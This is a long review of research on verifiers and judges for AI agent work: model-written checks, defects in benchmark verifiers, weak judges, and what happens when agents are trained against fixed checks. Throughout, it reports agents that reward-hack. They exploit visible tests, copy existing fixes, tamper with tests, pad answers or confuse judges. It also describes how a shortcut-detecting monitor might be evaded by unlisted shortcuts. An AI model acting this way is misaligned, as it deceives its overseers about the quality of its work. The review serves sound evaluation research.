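Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a check for a shop task in which a customer wants to exchange a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, it carried out the exchange, saved the resulting database state and compared attempts with it. This check accepted all nine correct attempts and rejected all eight wrong ones. In Pi, where the model couldn't run its commands, it wrote down the exchange it expected without confirming that it worked, and the check rejected every attempt.

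### Rules that the task doesn't mention

A check can also be wrong because the task description leaves out some of the requirements. For example, a customer who asks for a refund doesn't mention the company's policy that the agent must ask for confirmation first and report the result afterwards.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, whose team overlaps with that of VerifierBench, built a system that tries to supply what the writer of a check is missing. It makes three additions to OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent:

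- A statement of the evidence lists exactly what the check will receive when it runs. If that evidence can't settle a requirement, the model should leave it unchecked instead of inventing a test for it.
- A library holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. The model searches it and uses only the rules that apply to the task.
- Nine principles tell the model, for example, to judge results instead of methods, to fail attempts that only claim success, and to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

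The library made the difference on one airline task. A customer wanted the cheapest flight in basic economy and asked to use the full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives silver members one free bag in this class, but the model writing the check could not see the policy. Claude Code without the additions found no existing basic-economy booking with a bag in the database, so its check required zero bags and rejected the correct booking. With the additions, it found a rule in the library from another task that gave a silver member two free bags in ordinary economy, and correctly guessed that basic economy would allow one fewer.

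The model got that right as much by lucky inference as by looking up a rule. An airline could avoid the guesswork by giving the model its baggage policy, but the problem is more serious for rules that nobody has written down.

### When the database contradicts the agent

The statement of evidence also specifies which kind of evidence takes priority when two kinds conflict. If comparing the database before and after an attempt can settle a requirement, the result of that comparison stands, whatever the trajectory shows.

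In one banking task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity, which creates a record in the database. One wrong attempt included the whole conversation, with the customer's date of birth, but not the step that logs the verification. OpenCode's ordinary check passed this attempt because it accepted either a database record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer gave them. The Veritas check required the record, so it failed the attempt.

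The database takes priority over the trajectory only for things the database records. A lookup leaves the database unchanged, so the Veritas check used the trajectory to confirm that the agent had looked up the customer's transactions.

### How well the Veritas checks agree with official ones

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary agent programs, all running the model GLM-5.2. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the verdicts agreed with each benchmark's official ones, counting a missing verdict as an error.

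| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best ordinary program | OpenCode without the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Veritas's lead over the best ordinary program could be due to chance, since two identical runs of Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, about as much as the largest lead in the table. Its lead over plain OpenCode on τ²-bench is much larger, but the researchers developed the additions on those same tasks and took the airline rules from other tasks in the same benchmark. The two terminal benchmarks are a fairer test because the researchers didn't use them in the design. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary program Codex did better than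 Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

Extra information could make the checks worse. On τ²-bench, removing the nine principles but keeping the rules and the statement of evidence reduced kappa from 0.79 to 0.25, well below plain OpenCode's. The model wrote more conditions, and its checks rejected more correct attempts.

The Veritas checks were still too strict on Terminal-Bench, where they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Agreement on τ²-bench and SWE-bench is weak evidence of how the checks handle unusual correct attempts, because each task had only two or three attempts to judge, and at most one or two of them were correct. VerifierBench tests this more thoroughly, with about seven correct attempts per task.

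In one of two science tasks that the model writing the check couldn't solve itself, the agent had to predict which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature. Two ordinary programs, running Qwen and Gemini models, guessed the answer and wrote checks that required it, so the checks rejected the reference solution. The Veritas checks tested only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. They gave the right result on all seven attempts, but only because the wrong attempts had missing or damaged answer files. A wrong answer would have passed if it was correctly formatted and its positions held the right kind of amino acid.

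In the other task, the agent has to write a program that finds damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The Veritas check altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points, then tested whether the program found those points. It therefore rejected a placeholder program that always returned the center of the plate, which plain OpenCode's check had accepted. The check started from the answer and worked backwards, as people do when they write search questions. Making up a case with a known answer was far easier than writing a program that could locate real damage.

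### Defects in the official checks

Both teams had to audit the official verifiers before using them as a standard, and found many defects. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks. They removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. They also removed five tool-call tasks whose answer keys contradicted their own rules on default values, and three SWE-bench tasks with faults in how the script read or scored test results.

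Zhang and colleagues introduced small errors into reference solutions and ran the official verifiers on the results. They examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. In 33, the verifier accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. In 24 others, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, for example because the agent should refuse the request. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and it got full marks on 23 of these tasks.

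Other benchmarks had similar problems. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, a fix with one section removed still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, 27 of 82 verifiers passed a wrong attempt or failed a correct one. One verifier meant to check a survival analysis only searched the script's text for five patterns, so it passed a script that replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers. On MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, the judge gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded the same answer twice.

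Zhang and colleagues conclude that official verifiers tend to be too lenient and model-written ones too strict. One plausible reason is that benchmark authors normally run the reference solution, so they notice if their verifier rejects it, while a model writing a check may never see a correct attempt. But the audit was also better at finding leniency than strictness. On the two terminal benchmarks, almost every attempt was the reference solution or a damaged copy of it, so the audit would have missed a verifier that rejected a different correct approach. The audits of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro found many tests that were too strict.

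### Checks that copy the code in front of them

A model can test its check on a working program, but the program can also mislead the model about what the task requires. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement, a project and an existing implementation. The agents had to write a check that rejected a version that violated the requirement and accepted every version that satisfied it, including versions that differed in ways the requirement allowed.

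The best agent, running on GLM-5.3, did this on 62.9% of 291 tasks. Across the four agents, the checks caught the violation on 65% to 82% of tasks, but on 15% to 27% they rejected an implementation that the requirement permitted. The benchmark ran each check on a few versions of the program, so it may have missed other faults in the checks.

The researchers then repeated 100 tasks but showed the agents the version of the code that violated the requirement. They told the agents to follow the requirement rather than the code, but didn't tell them whether the code was correct. The share of tasks with a fully correct check fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. With Claude Opus 5, the share of violations caught fell from 66% to 33%. When one of its checks rejected the code it had seen, the model usually treated the check as wrong and changed it.

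An agent that misreads an issue can similarly repeat the mistake in the tests it writes for its own patch. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that many wrong patches pass such tests. Before training, only 26.8% of the patches that passed one model's tests were correct. Training the model to write tests that detect known wrong patches raised this to 41.7%.

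Tests seem to catch more faults when the model writing them hasn't seen the code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services. A model that worked from the specification in a new conversation caught more of them than the builder's own tests did, though it occasionally wrote a wrong test. A model from a different company did not catch any more faults, so in this small study the new conversation mattered more than the choice of model.

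### Building a program and testing it

VerifierBench can't show whether writing a check is harder than doing the task, because Yin and colleagues didn't have the same models attempt the tasks. Published success rates on the six source benchmarks would not settle the question either, because they cover different selections of tasks and developers often obtain them with other agent programs. The choice of agent program can change the VerifierBench score by more than 20 points.

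*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) directly compares building applications with testing them. The researchers wrote detailed specifications for 165 command-line applications. Each model built an application from its specification in one run and wrote a test suite from the same specification in another. The researchers ran the models' applications against a reference test suite. They ran the models' tests against a correct version of the application and against versions with one planted fault each.

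| Model | Reference tests its application passed | Its own tests that were valid | Planted faults its tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.8% | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 74.1% | 19.3% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The agents' tests do have clear gaps. For example, the specification for an application that searches files for patterns says that it accepts several files at once, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one, so it missed a faulty version that ignored the second. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a correct version to experiment with hardly changed the share of faults it caught (38.1%), so an unclear specification was not the main problem.

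But the percentages for building and testing aren't directly comparable. The typical reference suite has 679 tests, so an application that passes 92% of them fails more than 50. It would count as a failure on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, where every test must pass. The planted faults are deliberately subtle, and for most of them, only one reference test fails. If an application had five independent faults, a suite that catches 55% of single faults would miss all five less than 2% of the time, so most of the models' own applications would probably fail it.

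The suite would also reject correct applications. If 4% of 500 tests are invalid, a correct application fails 20 tests, and one failure is enough to reject it. Egashira and colleagues had a correct version of each application, so they could find and remove the invalid tests before counting the faults caught. A developer building something new has no such version. The comparison therefore shows that a model can be good at building an application without writing thorough tests for it, but not that judging a finished application is harder than building it.

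### A reusable check or a verdict on one attempt

Judging a single attempt is easier than writing a reusable check, because the check's author has to decide in advance how to treat every tool an agent might use. If the agent looked up a customer's disputes, for example, a judge can assess whether that particular lookup did any harm.

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 48 tasks in copies of workplace services such as Slack and Box. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, wrote checks that could read the services' data from before and after an attempt. The same models also judged each attempt directly, without a written check, using up to 12 steps to inspect the same data. Each approach's score was the average of the share of correct attempts it accepted and the share of wrong attempts it rejected.

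On the data they were written for, Flash's checks had an average accuracy of 96.4% and Pro's 92.5%, while fresh judgments by the same models averaged 97.7% and 98.2%. When the data was changed so that the same instruction required a different result, the checks dropped to 93.2% and 90.4%, while fresh judgments stayed at about 97%. Judging each attempt was therefore more accurate, but not by much, and it required running a model every time. On the changed data, Flash's fresh judgments also passed 5.2% of the wrong attempts, compared with 2.1% for its checks.

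Some of the checks failed because they hard-coded the expected answer. One task required the agent to edit several records without changing the status of a plot of land. The status was "Active" when Pro wrote one of its checks, so the check required "Active". When the status started as "Dormant" instead, the check rejected agents that correctly left it alone and accepted one that changed it. Another of Pro's checks compared the status before and after the attempt, and worked in both cases.

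These checks were far more accurate than the ones for state tasks in VerifierBench, which accepted 27.7% of correct attempts on average. The two benchmarks used different tasks and models, but the checks in AgentProofBench could also read the final data directly instead of replaying the agent's actions. As with desktop tasks, the data a check can access may matter as much as who writes the check.

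Ning and colleagues also used some of Pro's checks to decide when an agent could stop working. They tried 44 pairings of an agent's attempt with a check, starting each from two points in the attempt. If the check rejected the work, the agent could continue up to twice, but was told only that its work had not been accepted. Of the 33 pairings whose checks had made no errors on the changed data, 32 produced correct work from both starting points, compared with one of the 11 pairings with faulty checks. The faulty checks rejected correct work, and the agent sometimes then spoiled it. In this experiment, the most reliable policy was to use no check, ask the agent twice to finish the request while preserving completed work, and then accept the result.

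## What happens to a check when an agent is trained against it

Developers use checks to train agents as well as to judge finished work. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the verifier accepts a faulty attempt, the agent learns to repeat a mistake that the check doesn't catch.

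*The Verification Horizon* argues that this pressure eventually ruins any fixed check. Nobody can measure directly what a user wants, so every test suite, rubric or judge is a stand-in for it. The stand-in is incomplete because users leave much unsaid and often discover what they expected only when a result violates it. Training then widens the gap between the check and what the user wants, because it rewards every attempt that passes, even one that passes without doing what the user wanted. An agent may learn to raise its score without doing the task any better, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Or nearly every attempt may pass, so the scores no longer distinguish good work from bad. The Qwen team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as the agent improves.

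The team rates checks on three criteria. *Scalability* means that a check is cheap enough to run on the huge number of attempts that training requires. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the verdict reflects. *Robustness* is whether verdicts stay accurate on unusual work and as the agent gets better at passing. The team says most checks meet only two. Unit tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. Judges based on language models are cheap and can capture more of the intent, but a strong agent can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive for training.

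These ratings are rough. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. In the Qwen team's coding experiment, an agent got past a large number of unit tests.

### Drawing many attempts and keeping one that passes

Running an agent repeatedly until an attempt passes a check puts milder pressure on the check than training does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed how wrong results accumulate this way. The study used short programming tasks with two sets of tests, a basic set to determine when to stop and a much larger set to determine whether the program was correct.

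The tasks were divided into easy and hard for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote a correct program 87% of the time on the easy 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the hard 42%. In the calculation, the basic tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

On a hard task, an attempt therefore has a 13% chance of being correct and passing, and a 22% chance (a quarter of 87%) of being wrong and passing. Only 37% of the programs that pass are correct (the check's precision), compared with 96% on an easy task. The table uses these figures to follow 100 tasks, assuming that attempts at the same task are independent.

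| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 28.0 | 0.6 |

Going from one attempt to ten adds 15.5 correct programs and 17 wrong ones. Most easy tasks need only one attempt, so the later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where passing the check is weak evidence that a program is correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if more attempts required no resources.

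Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. If a share q of the attempts at a task pass, and the developer keeps one of the passes at random, the chance of ending up with a correct result after N attempts is

precision × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ].

More attempts bring the part in brackets closer to 1 but leave the precision unchanged. The developer can therefore never do better than 37% on the hard tasks above.

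Better agents make fewer errors, but the errors they do make can be harder for tests to catch. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed their tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. Iyengar looked only at wrong programs and found that the share that passed the basic tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If the weaker model is right on 10% of attempts and the stronger one on 90%, then at these rates 88% of the weaker model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the stronger model's. As agents improve, a fixed test suite can therefore get much worse at catching errors, even if nobody trains against it, while a pass becomes better evidence that the work is correct.

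Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems got past at least six of the eight judges that Iyengar examined.

Agents can also revise their work after seeing test results. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some agents did exploit the visible tests deliberately, but an agent that tries to build each feature correctly but fails to make them work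 together has made an ordinary mistake.

### Training on the verdicts

Unlike selection, training changes which attempts the agent makes. If a verifier passes all correct work, the share of attempts that are correct is q × precision, where q is the share of attempts that pass and precision is the share of passed attempts that are correct. Training raises q, but the verdicts don't prevent precision from falling. If q rises from 60% to 90% while precision falls from 90% to 50%, the share of correct attempts falls from 54% to 45%, even though the agent's score rises by half.

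In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced an extreme case with a small language model. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each task included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, 99.4% of answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues had set this up to go wrong by first training the model on a mixture of answers, 30% of which were wrong but would pass the check. In a simpler simulation, correctness improved along with the score when one in ten accepted answers was wrong at the start, but fell throughout when half were.

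The researchers also prove that developers cannot, in general, detect this from the training record (the tasks, attempts and verdicts), because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Developers need information from outside the check. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

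### The Qwen team's coding experiment

The Qwen team trained coding agents on bug fixes collected from GitHub and used tests to check the agents' work. Some tasks were accidentally unsuitable, like those in SWE-bench. One task's instruction was only "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task's tests expected a misspelled message.

To filter out such tasks, the team built a judge that could explore each project and run commands, and compared its labels with people's. Depending on the setup, its F1 was 0.91 to 0.95 on whether the instruction was clear, but only 0.75 to 0.81 on whether the tests matched the instruction. The second question requires working out what the tests cover, and the judge did best when it had access to the developer's fix. Training on the tasks that passed this imperfect filter still improved results on two SWE-bench variants, but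 made little difference on a third.

A second problem was that some attempts passed because the agent cheated, either by finding an existing copy of the solution or by interfering with the tests. Tests that run on the finished code cannot show how the agent produced it. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that searches the whole trajectory for signs of known shortcuts and reduces the reward for attempts that use them. After each stretch of training, a model reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

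| Average over three SWE-bench variants | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed legitimately | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed by illegitimate means | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction credits both the task filter and the monitor, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The test results alone would suggest that the monitor made the agent worse. The rise in legitimate passes probably overstates the gain in skill, though, because an agent that copied a fix might have been able to write one itself.

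The 0.56% is harder to interpret because it comes from the same monitor the agent trained against. If the agent learned a shortcut not on the list, passes that used it would count as legitimate. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a trained system twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers it has never trained against. A system that has really improved should do well on both.

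### Web pages, user feedback and whole projects

For web pages, the team first tried judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. One such judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When the team used such judges in training, the agent learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score.

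A newer judge plans a series of clicks and other actions, runs them in a browser and scores recordings of what happens. Training with this judge gave higher test scores, and the code stayed about the same length. Padding the code does little to raise a score that depends mainly on how the page behaves.

The team regards users as the most faithful verifiers. It collected about 125,000 records of the company's engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a model label each user reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% of replies showed approval and 20% showed rejection. A model trained towards the approved work and away from the rejected work scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same records. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

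The users' reactions clearly contain useful information. But the agent learned from old conversations and couldn't adapt to its users, so the experiment doesn't test whether their feedback would stay reliable if it could. An agent could still learn to hide its faults from users.

The Qwen team used an agent to evaluate whole software projects built from a specification. Early versions of the evaluator often judged code without running it, repaired faults before scoring them, or excused failing tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects, as measured by the projects' original tests, in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. Adding still more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4%.

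Training on projects that an evaluator had approved gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size. Training on all the projects, about twice as many, raised the score further, to 24.8.

### Whether every fixed check fails

Other experiments suggest that what happens to a fixed check depends on the kind of mistake it makes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a task whose exact score they could compute. The model had to name which of ten facts, such as the user's role, had decided whether a security policy allowed or blocked an action. Its true score was 0.73 before this training.

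| Check used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Cannot tell some related facts apart | 0.84 and 0.81 (two runs) |
| Looks only at the decision | 0.71 |
| Gives no penalty for irrelevant facts | 0.67 |

With the last check, the model learned to pad its answers, in one case naming eight facts when only three had determined the decision. The check scored this model at 0.94 while the model's true score fell. The check that scored only the decision gave nearly every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The check that mixed up related facts did little or no harm, and the same was true of a language model used as a judge. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that developers should worry most about checks that give too much credit for something the agent can easily do. Their training runs were short,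 so a check that worked for 150 steps might still fail in a longer run.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge awarding points from a rubric. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly awarded points that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

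A more robust judge also didn't make the check more faithful, in the Qwen team's terms, because it couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the model's answers from before training. After training, its answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

Sometimes a small change to a check is enough to stop an agent from exploiting it. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, an agent learned to write output that confused the judge. Adding a simple check of the output's style prevented this in later runs.

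### Has checking become harder than doing?

The Qwen team's experiments support the claim that a check can lose much of its value as an agent learns to pass it, if developers leave the check unchanged. The team also believes that checking a coding agent's work has become harder than doing the task, but the paper doesn't compare the resources or accuracy of checking with those of doing the same tasks.

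The repaired checks also worked, at least by the team's own measures, without redoing the work. The monitor didn't need to be able to write a fix to detect that an agent had copied one, and the browser judge didn't need to build a page to find a button that did nothing. The judge that filtered coding tasks took an average of 24 to 37 turns per task, depending on the setup, but developers need to run it only once per task and can then use the tests on any number of attempts.

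To keep a check useful, someone has to keep looking for new shortcuts and auditing work that passed. Auditing was easy for Moya and colleagues because they knew the right answers. For professional work like GDPval's, expert review took about 27% as long as the task. At that rate, auditing a quarter of the accepted work would take about 7% of the time experts would need to do all of it themselves. This estimate is rough, since a quarter may be too little for harder tasks and experts also make mistakes, but checking could take much longer than this and still take less time than doing the work.

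*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Like Wentworth's argument, the theorem does not rule out a check that takes little work and is usually right about the patches an agent actually writes.

The claim that checking is harder than building is most plausible for whole software projects, where an evaluator may have to work out and test hundreds of requirements. Even the best evaluator failed to choose the best version about 30% of the time. But to support the claim, the team would also have to measure how much effort the same model needs to build a project and how often it succeeds.

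## When the judge is weaker than the agent

A judge is weaker than the agent if it would be less likely to complete the agent's task. A supervisor might use a weaker judge to save money, or because no stronger model exists. People are also weaker judges when they supervise an agent that is better at the work than they are. Some of the best results, however, come from judges that are stronger than the agent. The Universal Verifier, for example, ran on GPT-5.2 and checked an agent with 7 billion parameters.

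### Questions with known answers

The clearest measurements come from ordinary questions, not agent tasks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model answered every question 64 times, then judged a sample of all the models' answers without seeing the correct answer. This let the researchers vary the strength of the answering model and the judge separately.

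A question's difficulty was measured by how often the models got it right. Judges recognized correct answers more often on easier questions, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. Their written reasoning suggests that this is because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. On hard problems, 39% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

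The strength of the answering model mattered most when the answer was wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the difference is not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

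Models that were better at solving questions were generally better at judging answers, but the size of the improvement depended on how hard the questions were. Zhou and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On questions of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the judge's own success rate, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the score levelled off at about 65%, and on other hard questions stronger judges were no better than weaker ones. On easy questions, the score rose steadily until the judge could answer about 90% of them, and then much faster.

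A stronger judge therefore adds little when the answering model is strong. With the strongest models, keeping only the answers that GPT-4o passed raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the judge raised it by nearly as much. A judge can help a weaker model more if it can catch that model's errors. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

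### Coding agents of different strengths

Few experiments vary the strength of the judge and the agent separately on agent tasks. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of judged agent attempts, varies the judges by model family and reasoning effort instead. The closest test is in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), where three judges assessed patches by 35 versions of a simple coding agent for the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Most of the versions differed in the model they used. The judges saw only the issue and the patch. The weakest version solved 20% of the issues and the strongest 78%.

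| Judge | Correct patches failed (median agent) | Wrong patches passed (median agent) | Wrong patches passed (lowest and highest agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.6% | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22.2% | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% |

Among wrong patches for the same issue, all three judges passed those by the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those by the weaker half. They also passed more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones when the agents were stronger. Li then repeated the test with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, and found differences of 18 to 28 points.

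Results on web tasks are similar. Li reanalyzed 15 verifiers from AgentRewardBench, comparing how often they passed different agents' failed attempts at the same tasks. Every verifier passed failed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, more often than those by other agents, by an average of 5 percentage points. Every verifier also passed failed attempts by Llama 3.3, the least successful agent, less often than those by other agents. With only four agents, this could be a coincidence.

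The evidence from coding agents is stronger but has limits too. The agents differed in more than strength, so some other feature of their patches may have misled the judges. The tests may also have wrongly failed some good patches. GPT-5.5, which was shown the developer's fix, reviewed a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had passed, and it considered 23% of them correct. That share was no higher for the stronger agents, so overly strict tests probably don't explain the trend. Li also didn't measure how many of the issues the judges could fix themselves, so the results don't show what happens at the point where an agent becomes stronger than its judge.

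### How much a stronger judge helps

Giving older web judges a newer model mostly made them stricter. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared three sizes of Claude 5.5 on patches chosen to be hard to judge. All 90 patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests for Django, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later review of the labels. The judges could run the code and write their own tests.

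| Judge | Wrong patches passed, low effort | Wrong patches passed, high effort | Correct patches failed, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 (smallest) | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Opus 5.5 (largest) | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |

Haiku at high effort did better than Opus at low effort and cost less than a fifth as much. Extra effort can apparently make up for much of a judge's weakness, but even Opus at high effort passed nearly half of the wrong patches. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model that reviewed the tests concluded that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue did not require the behavior the tests checked.

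Model size was an even poorer guide to a judge's accuracy in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, where Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix bugs. About three quarters of the attempts were wrong. The judges received an organized summary of the changes, the requirements and what might be missing, but nobody had checked its claims. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rejected 70% of the wrong attempts, while Qwen3, with 235 billion, rejected only 28%. But Llama also rejected 75% of the correct ones. For all six judges, the rejection rate for wrong attempts was at most 10 percentage points higher than for correct ones, so all were close to guessing.

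One Django patch shows how reasonable a wrong fix can look. The issue asked for a database lookup to accept only true and false. GPT-5.4 added a condition that rejected any value not in `(True, False)` and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the lookup still accepted 1. The condition is in the right place and works for almost every value. To catch the error, a judge has to think of the exception that the agent missed.

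### A small judge with the best F1

Subramanian also tested Kev-4B, a judge with 4 billion parameters, on the 292 AgentRewardBench trajectories, which come from web tasks. Kev-4B returns a probability of success without writing out its reasoning. Its F1 was 75.0%, higher than that of any of the four large commercial judges, because it passed 88% of the successful attempts. But only 65.3% of the attempts it passed were successful (its precision), compared with 77% to 89% for the large judges.

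Kev-4B leads because its cutoff let it pass more attempts. When Subramanian compared how well the judges ranked attempts, regardless of cutoff, Kev-4B had an AUC of 88.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 93.3%. With its cutoff raised to match the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B passed only 29% of the successful attempts.

About 32% of these attempts succeeded, so the reported figures imply a false acceptance rate of about 22% for Kev-4B and 3% for Opus 5.5. If only 10% had succeeded, precision would have been about 31% for Kev-4B and 66% for Opus 5.5. A supervisor who picked the judge with the best F1 would therefore get low precision on hard tasks, where agents succeed less often.

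### What a pass from a weak judge is worth

The precision formula from the refund example is easier to use as odds. With p, r and a as before (the agent's success rate and the judge's false rejection and false acceptance rates), dividing the correct passes by the wrong ones gives the odds that a passed attempt is correct:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / a].

The first bracket is the odds that an attempt is correct before the judge checks it. A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − r)/a, which depends only on the judge's error rates.

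A hypothetical judge passes 80% of correct attempts and 15% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by about 5.3. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, a pass raises those odds from 3:7 to 16:7, which means about 70% of passed attempts are correct. If the agent's errors become subtler and the judge passes 40% of them, a pass only doubles the odds.

| Agent's success rate | Precision if 15% of wrong attempts pass | Precision if 40% of wrong attempts pass |
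|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% |

The 40% is realistic, since GPT-6 Sol passed 40% of the median agent's wrong patches. It passed 78% of the correct ones, so its passes also roughly doubled the odds that a patch was correct. A pass from Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5 mini multiplied the odds by only 1.3 or 1.4. When Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen3-32B's mathematics, a pass could have multiplied the odds by at most 1.2, even if the judge had accepted every correct solution.

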